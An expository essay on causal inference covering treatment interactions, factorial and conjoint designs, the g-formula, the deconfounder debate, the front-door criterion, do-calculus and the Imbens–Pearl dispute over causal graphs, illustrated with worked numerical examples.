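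In a later *Educational note* on types of causes, Pearce and Vandenbroucke point out that researchers would design and analyze studies of obesity and of exercise in much the same way. The dispute therefore matters more for interpreting an estimate than for calculating it.

### Graph users who agree with Holland

Robins and Richardson use graphs but side with Holland, so this is not simply a dispute between Rubin's framework and Pearl's. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, they and Shpitser present separable effects as a theory that preserves "no causation without manipulation". Hernán also uses graphs, but he has questioned whether structural models are always scientifically meaningful, because different interventions on the same variable can have different effects. On the other side, Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that the logic of potential outcomes doesn't require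 interventions to be feasible.

The frameworks do differ in how much researchers must assume about variables that are not treatments. As Daniel and colleagues note, an SCM extends consistency to hypothetical interventions on every variable in the graph. A researcher who includes race as a covariate in an SCM therefore assumes that do(race) has a meaning. A SWIG defines potential outcomes only for the treatments the researcher chooses to split, so the researcher can include race as a covariate without assuming that anyone could change it.

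## How are effects defined when several treatments interact?

Suppose doctors can prescribe two drugs, A and B, and each may cause a rash (Y = 1). Every patient then has four potential outcomes, Y(a, b): Y(0, 0) with neither drug, Y(1, 0) with A alone, Y(0, 1) with B alone and Y(1, 1) with both. With k yes-or-no treatments there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten treatments give each patient 1,024 potential outcomes, of which we observe one. Cinelli and colleagues note that most research on causal inference has focused on a single yes-or-no treatment, although real causes often occur together.

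### Factorial experiments

A factorial experiment randomly assigns units to every combination of treatments. Textbooks often define its effects as coefficients in a regression. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, object that this ties the estimand to a model instead of to the purpose of the experiment. They define each effect for a single unit, as the average of half its potential outcomes minus the average of the other half. For two treatments,

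main effect of A = ½[Y(1, 0) + Y(1, 1)] − ½[Y(0, 0) + Y(0, 1)]

main effect of B = ½[Y(0, 1) + Y(1, 1)] − ½[Y(0, 0) + Y(1, 0)]

interaction = ½[Y(0, 0) + Y(1, 1)] − ½[Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 1)].

Multiplying the signs in the two main effects gives the signs in the interaction. (The paper's own two-treatment example misprints them, but its general rule gives this formula.)

Suppose the risks of a rash are as follows.

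| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 10% | 25% |
| With A | 20% | 40% |

Drug A adds 10 percentage points to the risk without B and 15 points with it, so its main effect is 12.5 points. The main effect of B is 17.5 points. The interaction is 2.5 points, half the difference between 15 and 10. Many authors don't halve the difference and would report an interaction of 5 points. The text below follows their convention.

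Ten treatments have 10 main effects, 45 interactions between pairs and 968 interactions among three or more treatments. To estimate any of them, researchers replace the average potential outcomes with the averages they observe for each combination, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased. The design is efficient because every unit contributes to every estimate. With 100 patients on each of the four drug combinations, researchers estimate the main effect of A by comparing 200 patients with the other 200, and they use the same 400 patients to estimate the main effect of B. The estimator's variance has the same form as Neyman's, including the term that researchers cannot estimate from the data.

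### Interaction depends on the scale

If the two drugs added their separate effects, the risk with both would be 10 + 10 + 15 = 35%. The actual risk is 40%, so there is a positive interaction of 5 percentage points on the additive scale. On the ratio scale, drug A alone doubles the risk and drug B alone multiplies it by 2.5, so if the ratios multiplied, the risk with both would be 5 times as high, or 50%. The actual risk is only 4 times as high, which is 0.8 of that product, so the same risks show a negative interaction on the ratio scale.

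This is hard to avoid. Write p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ for the four risks. The value of p₁₁ that means no interaction on the ratio scale exceeds the value that means no interaction on the difference scale by

p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀ − (p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀) = (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀)/p₀₀.

In the example, this difference is 15 points (50% minus 35%). It is zero only if at least one drug has no effect on its own. If each drug has an effect on its own and there is no interaction on one scale, there must be one on the other, so a report of "no interaction" means little unless it specifies the scale.

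For most decisions, the difference scale is more useful. Taking 100 patients off drug A prevents 15 rashes if they also take B and 10 if they don't. A doctor who can find a substitute for only some patients should therefore start with those on both drugs. A doctor who went by the ratios would start with those on A alone, because A doubles the risk for patients without B and multiplies it by only 1.6 for patients with B.

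We can also use the difference scale to learn about individuals if we assume that neither drug ever prevents a rash. Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0) is then 1 for patients who get a rash only from the combination, −1 for patients who get one from either drug alone but not without the drugs, and 0 for everyone else. Its average is 5%, so at least 5% of patients would get a rash from the two drugs together but not from either alone. Wang and colleagues note that a separate tradition, the sufficient-component cause framework, specializes in such mechanistic questions, and that causal graphs cannot express some of its quantities. A graph of the two drugs has the arrows A → Y ← B whether or not the drugs interact.

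### An effect that varies with a covariate

An interaction concerns what happens when someone sets both treatments. The claim that an effect varies with a covariate L is weaker, since it requires only that E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L = l] differ across values of l, not that anyone could change L.

Effect modification is easy to mistake for interaction. Suppose a trial randomizes drug A and records who takes drug B. Drug A raises the risk of harm by 15 percentage points among patients who take B and by 10 points among the rest. B might make A more dangerous, or older patients might be both more sensitive to A and more likely to take B, in which case stopping B would not make A safer. The trial can show which patients A harms most. To show that B is responsible, researchers would have to randomize B as well, or adjust for whatever affects both the use of B and the outcome.

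### Conjoint experiments

Political scientists often ask survey respondents to choose between fictional candidates whose age, party, experience and other attributes a computer picks at random. With eight attributes and three possible values for each, there are 6,561 possible candidates, far too many to compare one by one. Instead, these conjoint experiments usually estimate the effect of one attribute, A, averaged over all the others, B:

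Σ_b {E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)]} · P(B = b).

This is called the average marginal component effect. If the computer picks A independently of the other attributes, researchers can estimate the effect without modeling how the attributes interact, by subtracting the average support for candidates with A = 0 from the average support for candidates with A = 1.

However, P(B = b) is the share of such candidates in the survey, which the researcher chose. Suppose long experience in office adds 12 points of support for candidates with a clean record but reduces support by 4 points for candidates involved in a corruption scandal. If half the fictional candidates have a scandal, the average effect of experience is 4 points. If only 5% do, which may be more realistic, it is 11.2 points. Both averages are correct, but the first is for a mix of candidates that real elections don't have. Researchers can pick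 attributes in realistic proportions or reweight the results afterward, but they then have to decide which real candidates to represent. The main effects in a factorial experiment have the same limitation. The 12.5-point effect of drug A gives equal weight to patients with and without B. If only 10% of patients take B, the average effect of A is 10.5 points.

### Treatments over time

A sequence of treatments is also a combination, but doctors may choose later treatments in response to the results of earlier ones. Suppose 2,000 patients visit a clinic twice. At the first visit, half of them, chosen by lottery, receive a drug (A₁ = 1). At the second visit, a doctor records whether each patient has symptoms (L = 1), then gives the drug (A₂ = 1) to 80% of those with symptoms and 20% of the others. The outcome Y is whether the patient goes to hospital within a year.

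| A₁ | L | Patients | Risk if A₂ = 0 | Risk if A₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 800 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 35% | 25% |

These invented figures come from a model in which each dose lowers every patient's risk of a hospital stay by 10 percentage points. The first dose also relieves symptoms. Half the patients are frail, which makes both symptoms and a hospital stay more likely, but nobody records who is frail.

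A regression of Y on A₁ and A₂ that leaves out symptoms gives a biased estimate of the second dose's effect. The dose appears to raise the risk by 1 point because the doctor gives it mainly to patients with symptoms, who are more often frail. Symptoms are therefore a confounder, and the usual remedy is to adjust for them.

But adjusting for symptoms gives the wrong effect for the first dose. Among patients with symptoms, the risk is 5 points higher for those who had the first dose than for those who didn't (60% against 55% without the second dose, and 50% against 45% with it). The difference is the same among patients without symptoms. It arises because symptoms are a collider on the path A₁ → L ← frailty → Y. In this example, everyone who has symptoms despite the first dose is frail, compared with 62.5% of those who have symptoms without it. With or without symptoms, the regression implies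 that two doses lower the risk by 5 points compared with none, when they actually lower it by 20. If symptoms themselves led to hospital stays, adjustment would also hide the benefit of relieving them.

Robins's solution is to adjust for L when estimating the effect of the second treatment but not the first. It relies on sequential ignorability, the assumption that each treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given what came before:

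A₁ ⟂ Y(a₁, a₂)

A₂ ⟂ Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L.

The lottery guarantees the first line. The second allows frailty to affect symptoms and outcomes, but the doctor must not respond to frailty except through the recorded symptoms. The derivation then takes four steps:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁]

= Σₗ E[Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L = l] · P(L = l | A₁ = a₁)

= Σₗ E[Y(a₁, a₂) | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂] · P(L = l | A₁ = a₁)

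= Σₗ E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂] · P(L = l | A₁ = a₁).

The steps use the lottery, averaging over L, the second line of sequential ignorability (with overlap), and consistency. The result is the g-formula. It differs from the ordinary adjustment formula in its weights, which are the shares of patients who have symptoms after a given first treatment, not the shares in the whole population. For the clinic,

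never treat: 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50

first visit only: 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40

second visit only: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40

always treat: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30.

Each dose lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and both together by 20, so there is no interaction on the difference scale. The formula also covers strategies that depend on symptoms. Treating everyone at the first visit and only patients with symptoms at the second gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.38.

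With ten visits, 1,024 treatment sequences are possible, and few patients will have followed any particular one. So researchers have to model how symptoms and outcomes depend on earlier treatment, and errors in those models can accumulate from visit to visit.

### The deconfounder

Sequential ignorability requires data on whatever influenced the treatments. Yixin Wang and David Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed that when a study has many treatments, the treatments can substitute for missing confounders. Their example is the effect of each actor on a movie's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because certain actors appear in action movies, which also earn more. But the cast lists reflect genre, since the same actors tend to appear together.

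In Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, the researcher first fits a factor model. This model uses an unobserved variable to explain why some treatments occur together, and assumes that the treatments are independent once we know its value. The researcher then estimates this variable for each movie from its cast, and finally adjusts for the estimate as a "substitute confounder". Geneticists have long used a similar method to adjust for ancestry when they study many genes. The deconfounder assumes that no unobserved confounder affects just one treatment. Wang and Blei argued that this assumption is weaker than ignorability, and that researchers can check how well the factor model fits.

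D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that under these assumptions the data do not determine the effects, even if the factor model is exactly right. Unless there is no confounding, we also need restrictions on how the outcome depends on the confounder. Suppose we know that 80% of all movies are action movies, that half the movies with a certain cast are action movies, and that half the movies with that cast are hits. If, with this cast, all action movies are hits and no other movies are, then giving every movie this cast would make 80% of them hits. If instead only the other movies are hits, the figure would be 20%. The data on casts and revenue are the same in both cases.

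The problem remains even if we can infer the genre exactly from the cast. D'Amour (2019) explains in a *Comment* that overlap then fails, because we never see that cast in a movie of another genre. If the treatments measure the confounder perfectly, we cannot also imagine changing them while the confounder stays the same.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, object to the central inference because a variable that makes the treatments independent of one another need not make them independent of the potential outcomes. They later gave a simple counterexample in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Two treatments are independent, like separate coin flips, and a potential outcome is 1 exactly when a person received one treatment but not both. There is no dependence between the treatments for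 a factor model to capture, yet together they determine the potential outcome.

Their 2019 comment also uses causal graphs to show what a substitute confounder might mistakenly include. If enrolling in one social program leads to a referral to another, a variable that makes the two enrollments independent has to include the referral, which is a consequence of treatment. The symptoms at the clinic pose the same difficulty.

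Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, denied any foundational errors. They agreed that nobody should use the method when treatments affect one another. When treatments do not, they argued, the substitute cannot contain consequences of treatment if the treatments determine it exactly, which they do in the limit of infinitely many treatments. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) explicitly assumed that the treatments determine the substitute exactly, along with one other assumption, and pointed out that the counterexamples violate these assumptions.

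In an update to their 2020 note, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control confounding. But if the substitute is a function of the treatments, the original theorems refer to impossible combinations, such as the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei acknowledge that overlap fails for the full set of treatments, so they rely on further conditions. For example, one of their theorems covers only comparisons between casts that imply the same value of the substitute.

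Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020) raise a practical objection to the deconfounder in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*. Adjusting for a function of the treatments adds no information to a regression that already includes them all. They prove that under the deconfounder's assumptions, an ordinary regression that ignores confounding also becomes unbiased as the number of treatments grows. Suppose one confounder affects the outcome and all m treatments with strength 1, and each treatment also has independent variation with variance 1. Their formula then gives each estimated effect a bias of 1/(m + 1). With 100 treatments this is only 0.01, but the errors all have the same sign, so the estimated effect of raising every treatment by one unit, the kind of change for which overlap is weakest, is still wrong by 0.99.

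Grimmer and colleagues also repeated all six simulation designs in the deconfounder papers and found that neither method was consistently better. In the movie data, both methods estimate that brief cameos by the comic-book writer Stan Lee increased the revenue of Marvel movies more than eightfold, contributing $15.5 billion. Adjusting for each movie's budget, the kind of shared confounder that the deconfounder should have captured, gives much more reasonable results.

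Most later work accepts that having many treatments helps only in combination with other assumptions. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) assumes that at least half the confounded treatments have no effect, or uses an additional variable that does not directly affect the outcome. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) also assumes that few treatments matter. Saha, Bates and Shah's *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) needs only three treatments, but it assumes that the confounder has a limited number of categories and that the outcome follows a known type of equation within each category. That equation supplies what was missing in the action movie example.

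*Spatial Deconfounder* (2025), which extends the deconfounder to interference between neighboring places, still describes it as restoring identification. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*. They look for factors that several treatments share, and where overlap is too weak, they estimate only the effects of changes that those factors do not explain. In data on Alzheimer's disease, their substitute recovered much of the adjustment that researchers would get from measuring biomarkers in spinal fluid, which they could check only because the data included those biomarkers.

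## Which framework works better with many variables?

The deconfounder uses other treatments in place of a missing confounder. Pearl's front-door criterion, published in 1995, uses a variable that lies between the treatment and the outcome. The criterion is the standard example of a result that is easy to find with a graph but hard to find otherwise.

Suppose job training (A) helps people find work (Y) only by getting them a license (M). An unmeasured trait (U), such as motivation, affects who takes the training and who finds work, but not who gets the license. The graph is A → M → Y, with A ← U → Y. We can't adjust for U, so the back-door criterion fails for the effect of A on Y. But we can estimate the effect of A on M and the effect of M on Y separately.

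The first half is the effect of training on licenses. The only other path between A and M is A ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks, so we can simply compare how often trained and untrained people get a license. The second half is the effect of a license on employment. Here the back-door path M ← A ← U → Y is open, but adjusting for A blocks it:

E[Y(m)] = Σₐ′ E[Y | M = m, A = a′] · P(A = a′).

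Putting the halves together gives the front-door formula,

E[Y(a)] = Σₘ P(M = m | A = a) · Σₐ′ E[Y | M = m, A = a′] · P(A = a′).

Suppose half the population takes the training, and 90% of them get a license, compared with 20% of the others. The table gives the share of each group with a job.

| | License | No license |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 50% |
| Untrained | 40% | 30% |

The raw difference is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.59 − 0.32 = 0.27. If everyone had a license, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% would have jobs, and if nobody did, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 40% would. Therefore

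E[Y(1)] = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.49

E[Y(0)] = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.42,

and the effect is 0.07. The other 20 points are the head start of people who choose training. We can see it in the table, where trained people do 20 points better than untrained people with the same license status. The formula attributes that whole gap to U, because it assumes training has no other way to help. If the course also taught useful skills, part of the gap would be a real effect and the formula would miss it.

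### The same result without a graph

Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, state the front-door assumptions in potential outcomes:

1. Training affects employment only through the license, so Y(a, m) = Y(m) for every person.
2. M(0) and M(1) are independent of A.
3. Among people with the same treatment, Y(m) is unrelated on average to M.

We also need consistency, and every combination of training and license must occur in the data.

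These three assumptions are not quite enough for the ATE. The third concerns the license status people actually had, but E[Y(1)] also depends on what would have happened to untrained people if they had taken the course. If the untrained people who would have earned a license are exactly the ones a license would help, all three assumptions can still hold, yet the formula gives the wrong answer. We therefore need Y(m) to be independent of M(a) given A for both values of a. Someone writing the list by hand can easily leave this condition out, but the graph includes it automatically because it has no two-headed arrow between M and Y.

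### Do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning expressions that contain do(a) into expressions that we can compute from observed data. Imbens gives the three rules in the simplified form of *The Book of Why*:

1. **Ignore an observation.** If Z blocks every path between W and Y once we erase the arrows into A, then P(Y | do(a), Z, W) = P(Y | do(a), Z).
2. **Replace setting with observing.** If Z blocks every back-door path from A to Y, then P(Y | do(a), Z) = P(Y | A = a, Z).
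3. **Drop an intervention.** If no chain of arrows leads from A to Y, then P(Y | do(a)) = P(Y).

The rules also apply when other interventions are already in place, using the graph that those interventions leave. For the front-door graph, the laws of probability give

P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(y | do(a), m) · P(m | do(a)),

and the rules deal with each factor on the right:

- P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a) by rule 2, because A and M have no open back-door path.
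- P(y | do(a), m) = P(y | do(a), do(m)) by rule 2, applied this time to M. Setting A has erased the arrow from U to A, so M and Y have no open back-door path either.
- P(y | do(a), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)) by rule 3, because A cannot affect Y once we fix M.
- P(y | do(m)) = Σₐ′ P(y | m, a′) · P(a′), which is the adjustment formula from the previous page of the argument: rule 2 replaces do(m) with m in the first factor, and rule 3 drops it from the second.

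The second step replaces an observation with an intervention so that the next step can remove A. It is the least obvious step because the replacement seems counterproductive.

### What the ID algorithm promises

Finding the right sequence of steps by hand is hard in a larger graph. The ID algorithm, which several researchers developed between 2002 and 2006, does this automatically. It sorts the variables into groups that two-headed arrows connect. If we leave U out of the front-door graph and draw A ↔ Y instead, the groups are {M} and {A, Y}. The algorithm then splits the distribution of the data into one factor for each group:

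P(a, m, y) = [P(m | a)] · [P(a) · P(y | a, m)].

Setting A removes it from the second group. Summing that factor over the values of A leaves Σₐ′ P(a′) · P(y | a′, m). Multiplying this by P(m | a) and summing over m gives the front-door formula again.

The algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a formula for the effect of an intervention whenever the graph determines that effect. If it fails, two models exist with the same graph and the same observed data but different effects, so no other method could succeed without further assumptions.

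This guarantee is strong but applies to a narrow problem. It assumes that the graph is correct and the distribution of the data is known, so it doesn't help a researcher who has drawn the wrong arrows or has too few observations. It also uses only assumptions that the graph can express, which exclude monotonicity and assumptions about how effects vary. The guarantee covers the effects of interventions, and although algorithms also exist for counterfactual quantities, they rely on independent errors.

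### Trapdoors and nested front doors

Gorbach and colleagues give two examples that are harder than the front-door graph. In the first, L₁ → L₂ → A → Y, and two-headed arrows connect L₁ with both A and Y. No choice of covariates blocks every back-door path from A to Y. The path A ← L₂ ← L₁ ↔ Y is open unless we adjust for L₁ or L₂. But L₁ is a collider on the path A ↔ L₁ ↔ Y, and L₂ is a consequence of L₁, so adjusting for either one opens that path.

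The effect is nonetheless identifiable:

P(Y(a) = y) = [Σₗ₁ P(y, a | l₁, l₂) · P(l₁)] / [Σₗ₁ P(a | l₁, l₂) · P(l₁)].

To see why, suppose we set L₂ to some value l₂. Adjusting for L₁ gives the probabilities that would result. The numerator is the probability that A = a and Y = y, and the denominator is the probability that A = a. With L₂ fixed, the only back-door path left between A and Y runs through the collider L₁. We have averaged over L₁ instead of holding it constant, so that path is blocked, and the ratio is the effect of setting A to a.

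L₂ is a trapdoor variable, which means we have to fix it at some value to use the formula, but any value will do. If the graph is right, every value gives the same answer in a large enough sample, so comparing the answers is a partial check on the graph. In small samples the choice of value affects the estimate, a problem Helske, Tikka and Karvanen studied in 2021. They also used such a graph to study the effect of education on income in Finland, with the grade average in primary school as the trapdoor variable.

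The second example has three observed covariates that form a front-door structure nested inside a larger one. Software implementing the graphical methods finds a formula with five intermediate functions, each a sum over the values of one covariate. Gorbach and colleagues say that a researcher could in principle derive the formula with potential outcomes. But the researcher would have to list every independence assumption without seeing the graph, work through many steps of algebra, and start again after any small change in the assumptions.

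### A calculus for potential outcomes

*A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019), by Daniel Malinsky, Ilya Shpitser and Thomas Richardson, restates the three rules of do-calculus without do-notation, using potential outcomes and single-world intervention graphs (SWIGs). The rules then correspond to ideas that economists and statisticians already use. The first becomes ordinary conditional independence. The second combines ignorability with consistency, so that if Y(a) ⟂ A | L, then P(Y(a) | L) = P(Y | A = a, L). The third is an exclusion restriction, under which Y(a) = Y if A does not affect Y.

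For the usual effects of interventions, the new calculus is equivalent to Pearl's. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* explains that it also covers quantities that do-notation cannot express, such as the average effect on the treated (ATT). *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* applies the calculus to effects along chosen paths within a subgroup. Its algorithm uses the second rule to remove as many conditioning variables as possible, finds the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining conditioning variables, and divides it by the distribution of those variables.

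Graphs, rather than Pearl's notation, make large models manageable. A researcher using potential outcomes can derive the same formulas but still reads the independences from a graph. Single-world intervention graphs (SWIGs) make this advantage available in both frameworks.

### Every missing arrow is a claim

With ten variables in a known causal order, there are 10 × 9/2 = 45 possible arrows. A researcher who draws 20 of them assumes that the other 25 direct effects are exactly zero. A researcher who also draws no two-headed arrows assumes that none of the 45 pairs has an unmeasured common cause. If each of these 70 assumptions has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the rest, the chance that they are all right is only 24%.

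Imbens thinks the main problem with large graphs is that missing arrows are hard to defend. He illustrates this with a graph that Pearl used in 1995 to introduce his methods. A farmer fumigates the soil to kill eelworms, and we want to know the effect on crop yield. The graph has seven variables, including the number of eelworms at four different times and the number of birds that eat them. Nobody has measured the birds or last season's eelworms. The graph has no arrow between 11 of the 21 pairs of variables, and the effect of fumigation is identifiable.

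Imbens suggests adding two arrows to the graph, since birds might eat the seeds and fumigation might affect the birds' other food. The first arrow alone makes the effect unidentifiable, because last season's eelworms would then influence both the decision to fumigate and, through the birds, the yield, with no measured variable on the path to adjust for. A conclusion that depends on birds never eating seeds is fragile, but the graph let us find this weakness quickly.

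Many missing arrows also don't matter. If eight of the ten variables are covariates and we adjust for all of them, it makes no difference which of the 28 pairs of covariates are connected by arrows. A researcher who assumes ignorability makes one assumption about one effect, while a researcher who draws a full graph makes assumptions about every variable. But the front-door and trapdoor formulas work only because specific arrows are missing, so a researcher who uses them has to justify leaving out those arrows.

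### Overlap with many covariates

Adding covariates creates a different problem, which a correct graph does not remove. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, describes a conflict between the two conditions for adjustment, ignorability and overlap. More covariates usually make ignorability more plausible, but they also predict treatment better, which makes overlap less plausible.

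Suppose half of all people get a treatment, and each covariate is a yes-or-no trait that 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated have. Suppose also that the traits are independent within each group. With one trait, everyone's propensity score is 0.4 or 0.6. With ten, about 18% of people have a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, and with 100, about 94% do. Each trait differs only modestly between the groups, but 100 of them together almost determine who gets treated.

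Most modern estimators need strict overlap, which means that every propensity score stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that in several settings, strict overlap forces the difference in means between the treated and control groups, averaged across covariates, toward zero as the number of covariates grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls this a strong requirement for an observational study. A study with very many covariates can satisfy strict overlap only if the groups were already nearly balanced on most of them. The problem is less severe when covariates largely repeat the same information.

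Imbens notes that discussions of causal graphs leave out overlap because they start by assuming that we know the distribution of the data. This is a fair criticism of the literature, but it isn't a reason to prefer ignorability to graphs. Lack of overlap is worst when a researcher adjusts for many covariates, say 100, to make ignorability plausible, and a graph can show that adjusting for ten of them is enough.

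The front-door formula has its own overlap condition. In Pearl's example, where smoking causes lung cancer through tar, estimating the ATE requires some smokers without tar and some nonsmokers with it.

### Who has used the front-door formula?

The statistician David Freedman objected to the smoking example because a gene that makes people smoke might also affect tar deposits, and smoking might cause cancer other than through tar. He also doubted that anyone could measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a dangerous workplace might cause both tar and cancer. Pearl replies in *The Book of Why* that he is not a cancer specialist and would defer to those who are. Another textbook that uses the example calls its assumptions unlikely. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth predicted in 1995 that situations where anyone could assume such a graph with confidence would be "exceptional".

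The record since then mostly supports them. In 2020, Imbens knew of no application in economics that explicitly used the criterion. *An expanded version of the front door criterion under the potential outcome framework* (2024) promotes the method but lists only three studies in the social sciences. Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin wrote two of them, on job training and early voting. Their job-training study uses signing up as the treatment and actually enrolling as the mediator, and its estimates come close to those of an experiment. But Glynn and Kashin say that the front-door assumptions do not hold for such programs.

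The third study is Bellemare and colleagues' analysis of more than 95 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Riders could authorize a shared ride for a lower fare. Of those who did, 8.7% left a tip, compared with 20.4% of other riders. Sharing may make people tip less, or thrifty people may choose to share. Thriftiness is unmeasured, but an algorithm decides whether a rider who authorizes sharing gets a companion, depending on who else is traveling the same way. Actual sharing is therefore the mediator M, and about 70% of those who authorized it did share.

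Nobody shares without authorizing it, so the study estimates the average effect on the treated (ATT). Among riders who authorized sharing, 8.6% of those who shared and 9.2% of those who rode alone left a tip. The front-door calculation with these averages is

0.70 × (8.6 − 9.2) ≈ −0.4 percentage points,

compared with a raw gap of −11.7. Bellemare and colleagues compare rides with similar fares between the same areas in the same two-hour period, and they also attribute almost all of the gap to the kind of person who authorizes sharing.

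This is a much better case than smoking, because we know roughly how the mediator comes about. The weak point is the assumption that authorizing a shared ride affects tips only through sharing. Authorizing one also lowers the fare, and people tip less on lower fares. Bellemare and colleagues treat the fare as a cause of the rider's choice and adjust for it, although the fare a rider pays also depends on that choice. Their main conclusion holds without this adjustment. Riders who expected company but got the car to themselves may also have been pleased and tipped more than usual. These effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of 11 points.

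Bellemare and colleagues expect similar opportunities wherever people choose A but something outside their control determines M, such as errors in the background checks that employers run on applicants. They also see front-door logic in a more common method, which predicts long-term effects from short-term ones. For example, an experiment measures how a program affects test scores, and a separate data set shows how test scores relate to adult earnings. Like the front-door method, it assumes that the program affects earnings only through the scores.

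### Imbens and Pearl on large models

Imbens accepts that graphs make it easier to answer some causal questions in complex models with many variables, and that few economists could work out by hand which effects such a model identifies. But he says economists rarely use such models. They prefer a few designs, such as instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, for which he says researchers have already worked out identification. When the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim asked on Twitter how anyone could handle 100 variables without graphs, the economist Jason Abaluck answered that nobody should base conclusions on a graph with 100 variables, because no one could evaluate the analysis. He would look for a research design that reduces the 100 variables to a familiar problem.

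Pearl replies that economists may be avoiding large models because they lack the graphs to handle them. He also argues that researchers have to choose valid controls anew for each instrument, rather than settling them once.

The second reply is correct. The formula for the complier effect is settled, but researchers have no theorem for choosing which neighborhood characteristics to adjust for when distance to the nearest college is the instrument for education. In Imbens's experience, economists adjust for everything measured before treatment and rarely go wrong. The evidence on M-bias suggests that this is usually safe, which limits how much a graph would add in a typical study, but it doesn't make Imbens's phrase true.

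Pearl's first reply is harder to judge. It would explain why economists rarely use large models, but so would Abaluck's view that such models are impossible to defend, and the eelworm example shows that Abaluck's worry is justified. Pearl points to epidemiology, where graphs became "a second language" after an influential paper in 1999. This shows that a field can adopt graphs widely, but Pearl offers no evidence that the field's estimates improved as a result.

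Imbens also argues that graphs lack convincing applications. Regression discontinuity, machine learning and synthetic controls, which compare a treated region with a weighted mix of others, spread through economics because detailed examples showed their benefits. Books on causal graphs mostly contain what Pearl himself calls toy models. Imbens challenges the field to find a new way to estimate the return to education. Economists have already adjusted for test scores and family background, compared twins, and used quarter of birth and distance to college as instruments.

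Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in this, but blames economists for rejecting graphs outright. He claims that no paper in econometrics had acknowledged structural causal models as an alternative. This is an exaggeration, since Imbens cites several that discuss them. Pearl also suspects that economists' best-known studies would have been more credible with graphs, but he doesn't show where any of them went wrong.

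The evidence has shifted a little toward Pearl since 2020. The ride-sharing study is a front-door application with a believable mediator. The Finnish study uses a trapdoor variable to estimate the effect of education on income, which is a new strategy for the question Imbens chose. *The Book of Why* presents the same graph as a puzzle, and Imbens had asked for a realistic example of it. But two studies in almost three decades don't show that the method is widely useful, and the Finnish result depends on missing arrows that an economist could easily dispute. Imbens was right that formulas of this kind would rarely apply. Graphs are more commonly used to decide what to adjust for, which doesn't require such formulas.

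The dispute has also softened. In 2025 Imbens joined Cinelli and four others in writing a survey that presents potential outcomes, structural equations and graphs as three closely related languages.

### A combined workflow

Wang and colleagues recommend using the frameworks together, in four steps:

1. Define the estimand in potential outcomes.
2. Express the assumptions in a graph or structural equations, and judge whether they are plausible.
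3. Establish identification, using blocked paths, do-calculus or its potential-outcome version, the ID algorithm, or the g-formula.
4. Choose an estimation method that suits the problem and the data.

They illustrate the steps with a 2018 study by Linbo Wang and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen on instrumental variables. The estimand is the average treatment effect (ATE) for everyone, not just for compliers. A graph and a SWIG then express exclusion and the independence of the instrument, Z, given L. An unmeasured confounder, U, still affects both treatment and outcome.

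With only these assumptions, the third step fails, since the graph does not determine the ATE. The study therefore adds an assumption that the graph cannot show. Suppose the instrument is an offer of job training. Let Δ be the amount by which the offer raises enrollment among people with given values of L and U, and let τ be the average effect of training on them. Among people who share L, the offer changes the average outcome by

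E[Δ · τ | L].

If either Δ or τ does not vary with U, this equals E[Δ | L] · E[τ | L]. We can observe the offer's effects on outcomes and on enrollment, so we divide the first by the second to get E[τ | L], and then average over L:

ATE = E[ (E[Y | Z = 1, L] − E[Y | Z = 0, L]) / (E[A | Z = 1, L] − E[A | Z = 0, L]) ].

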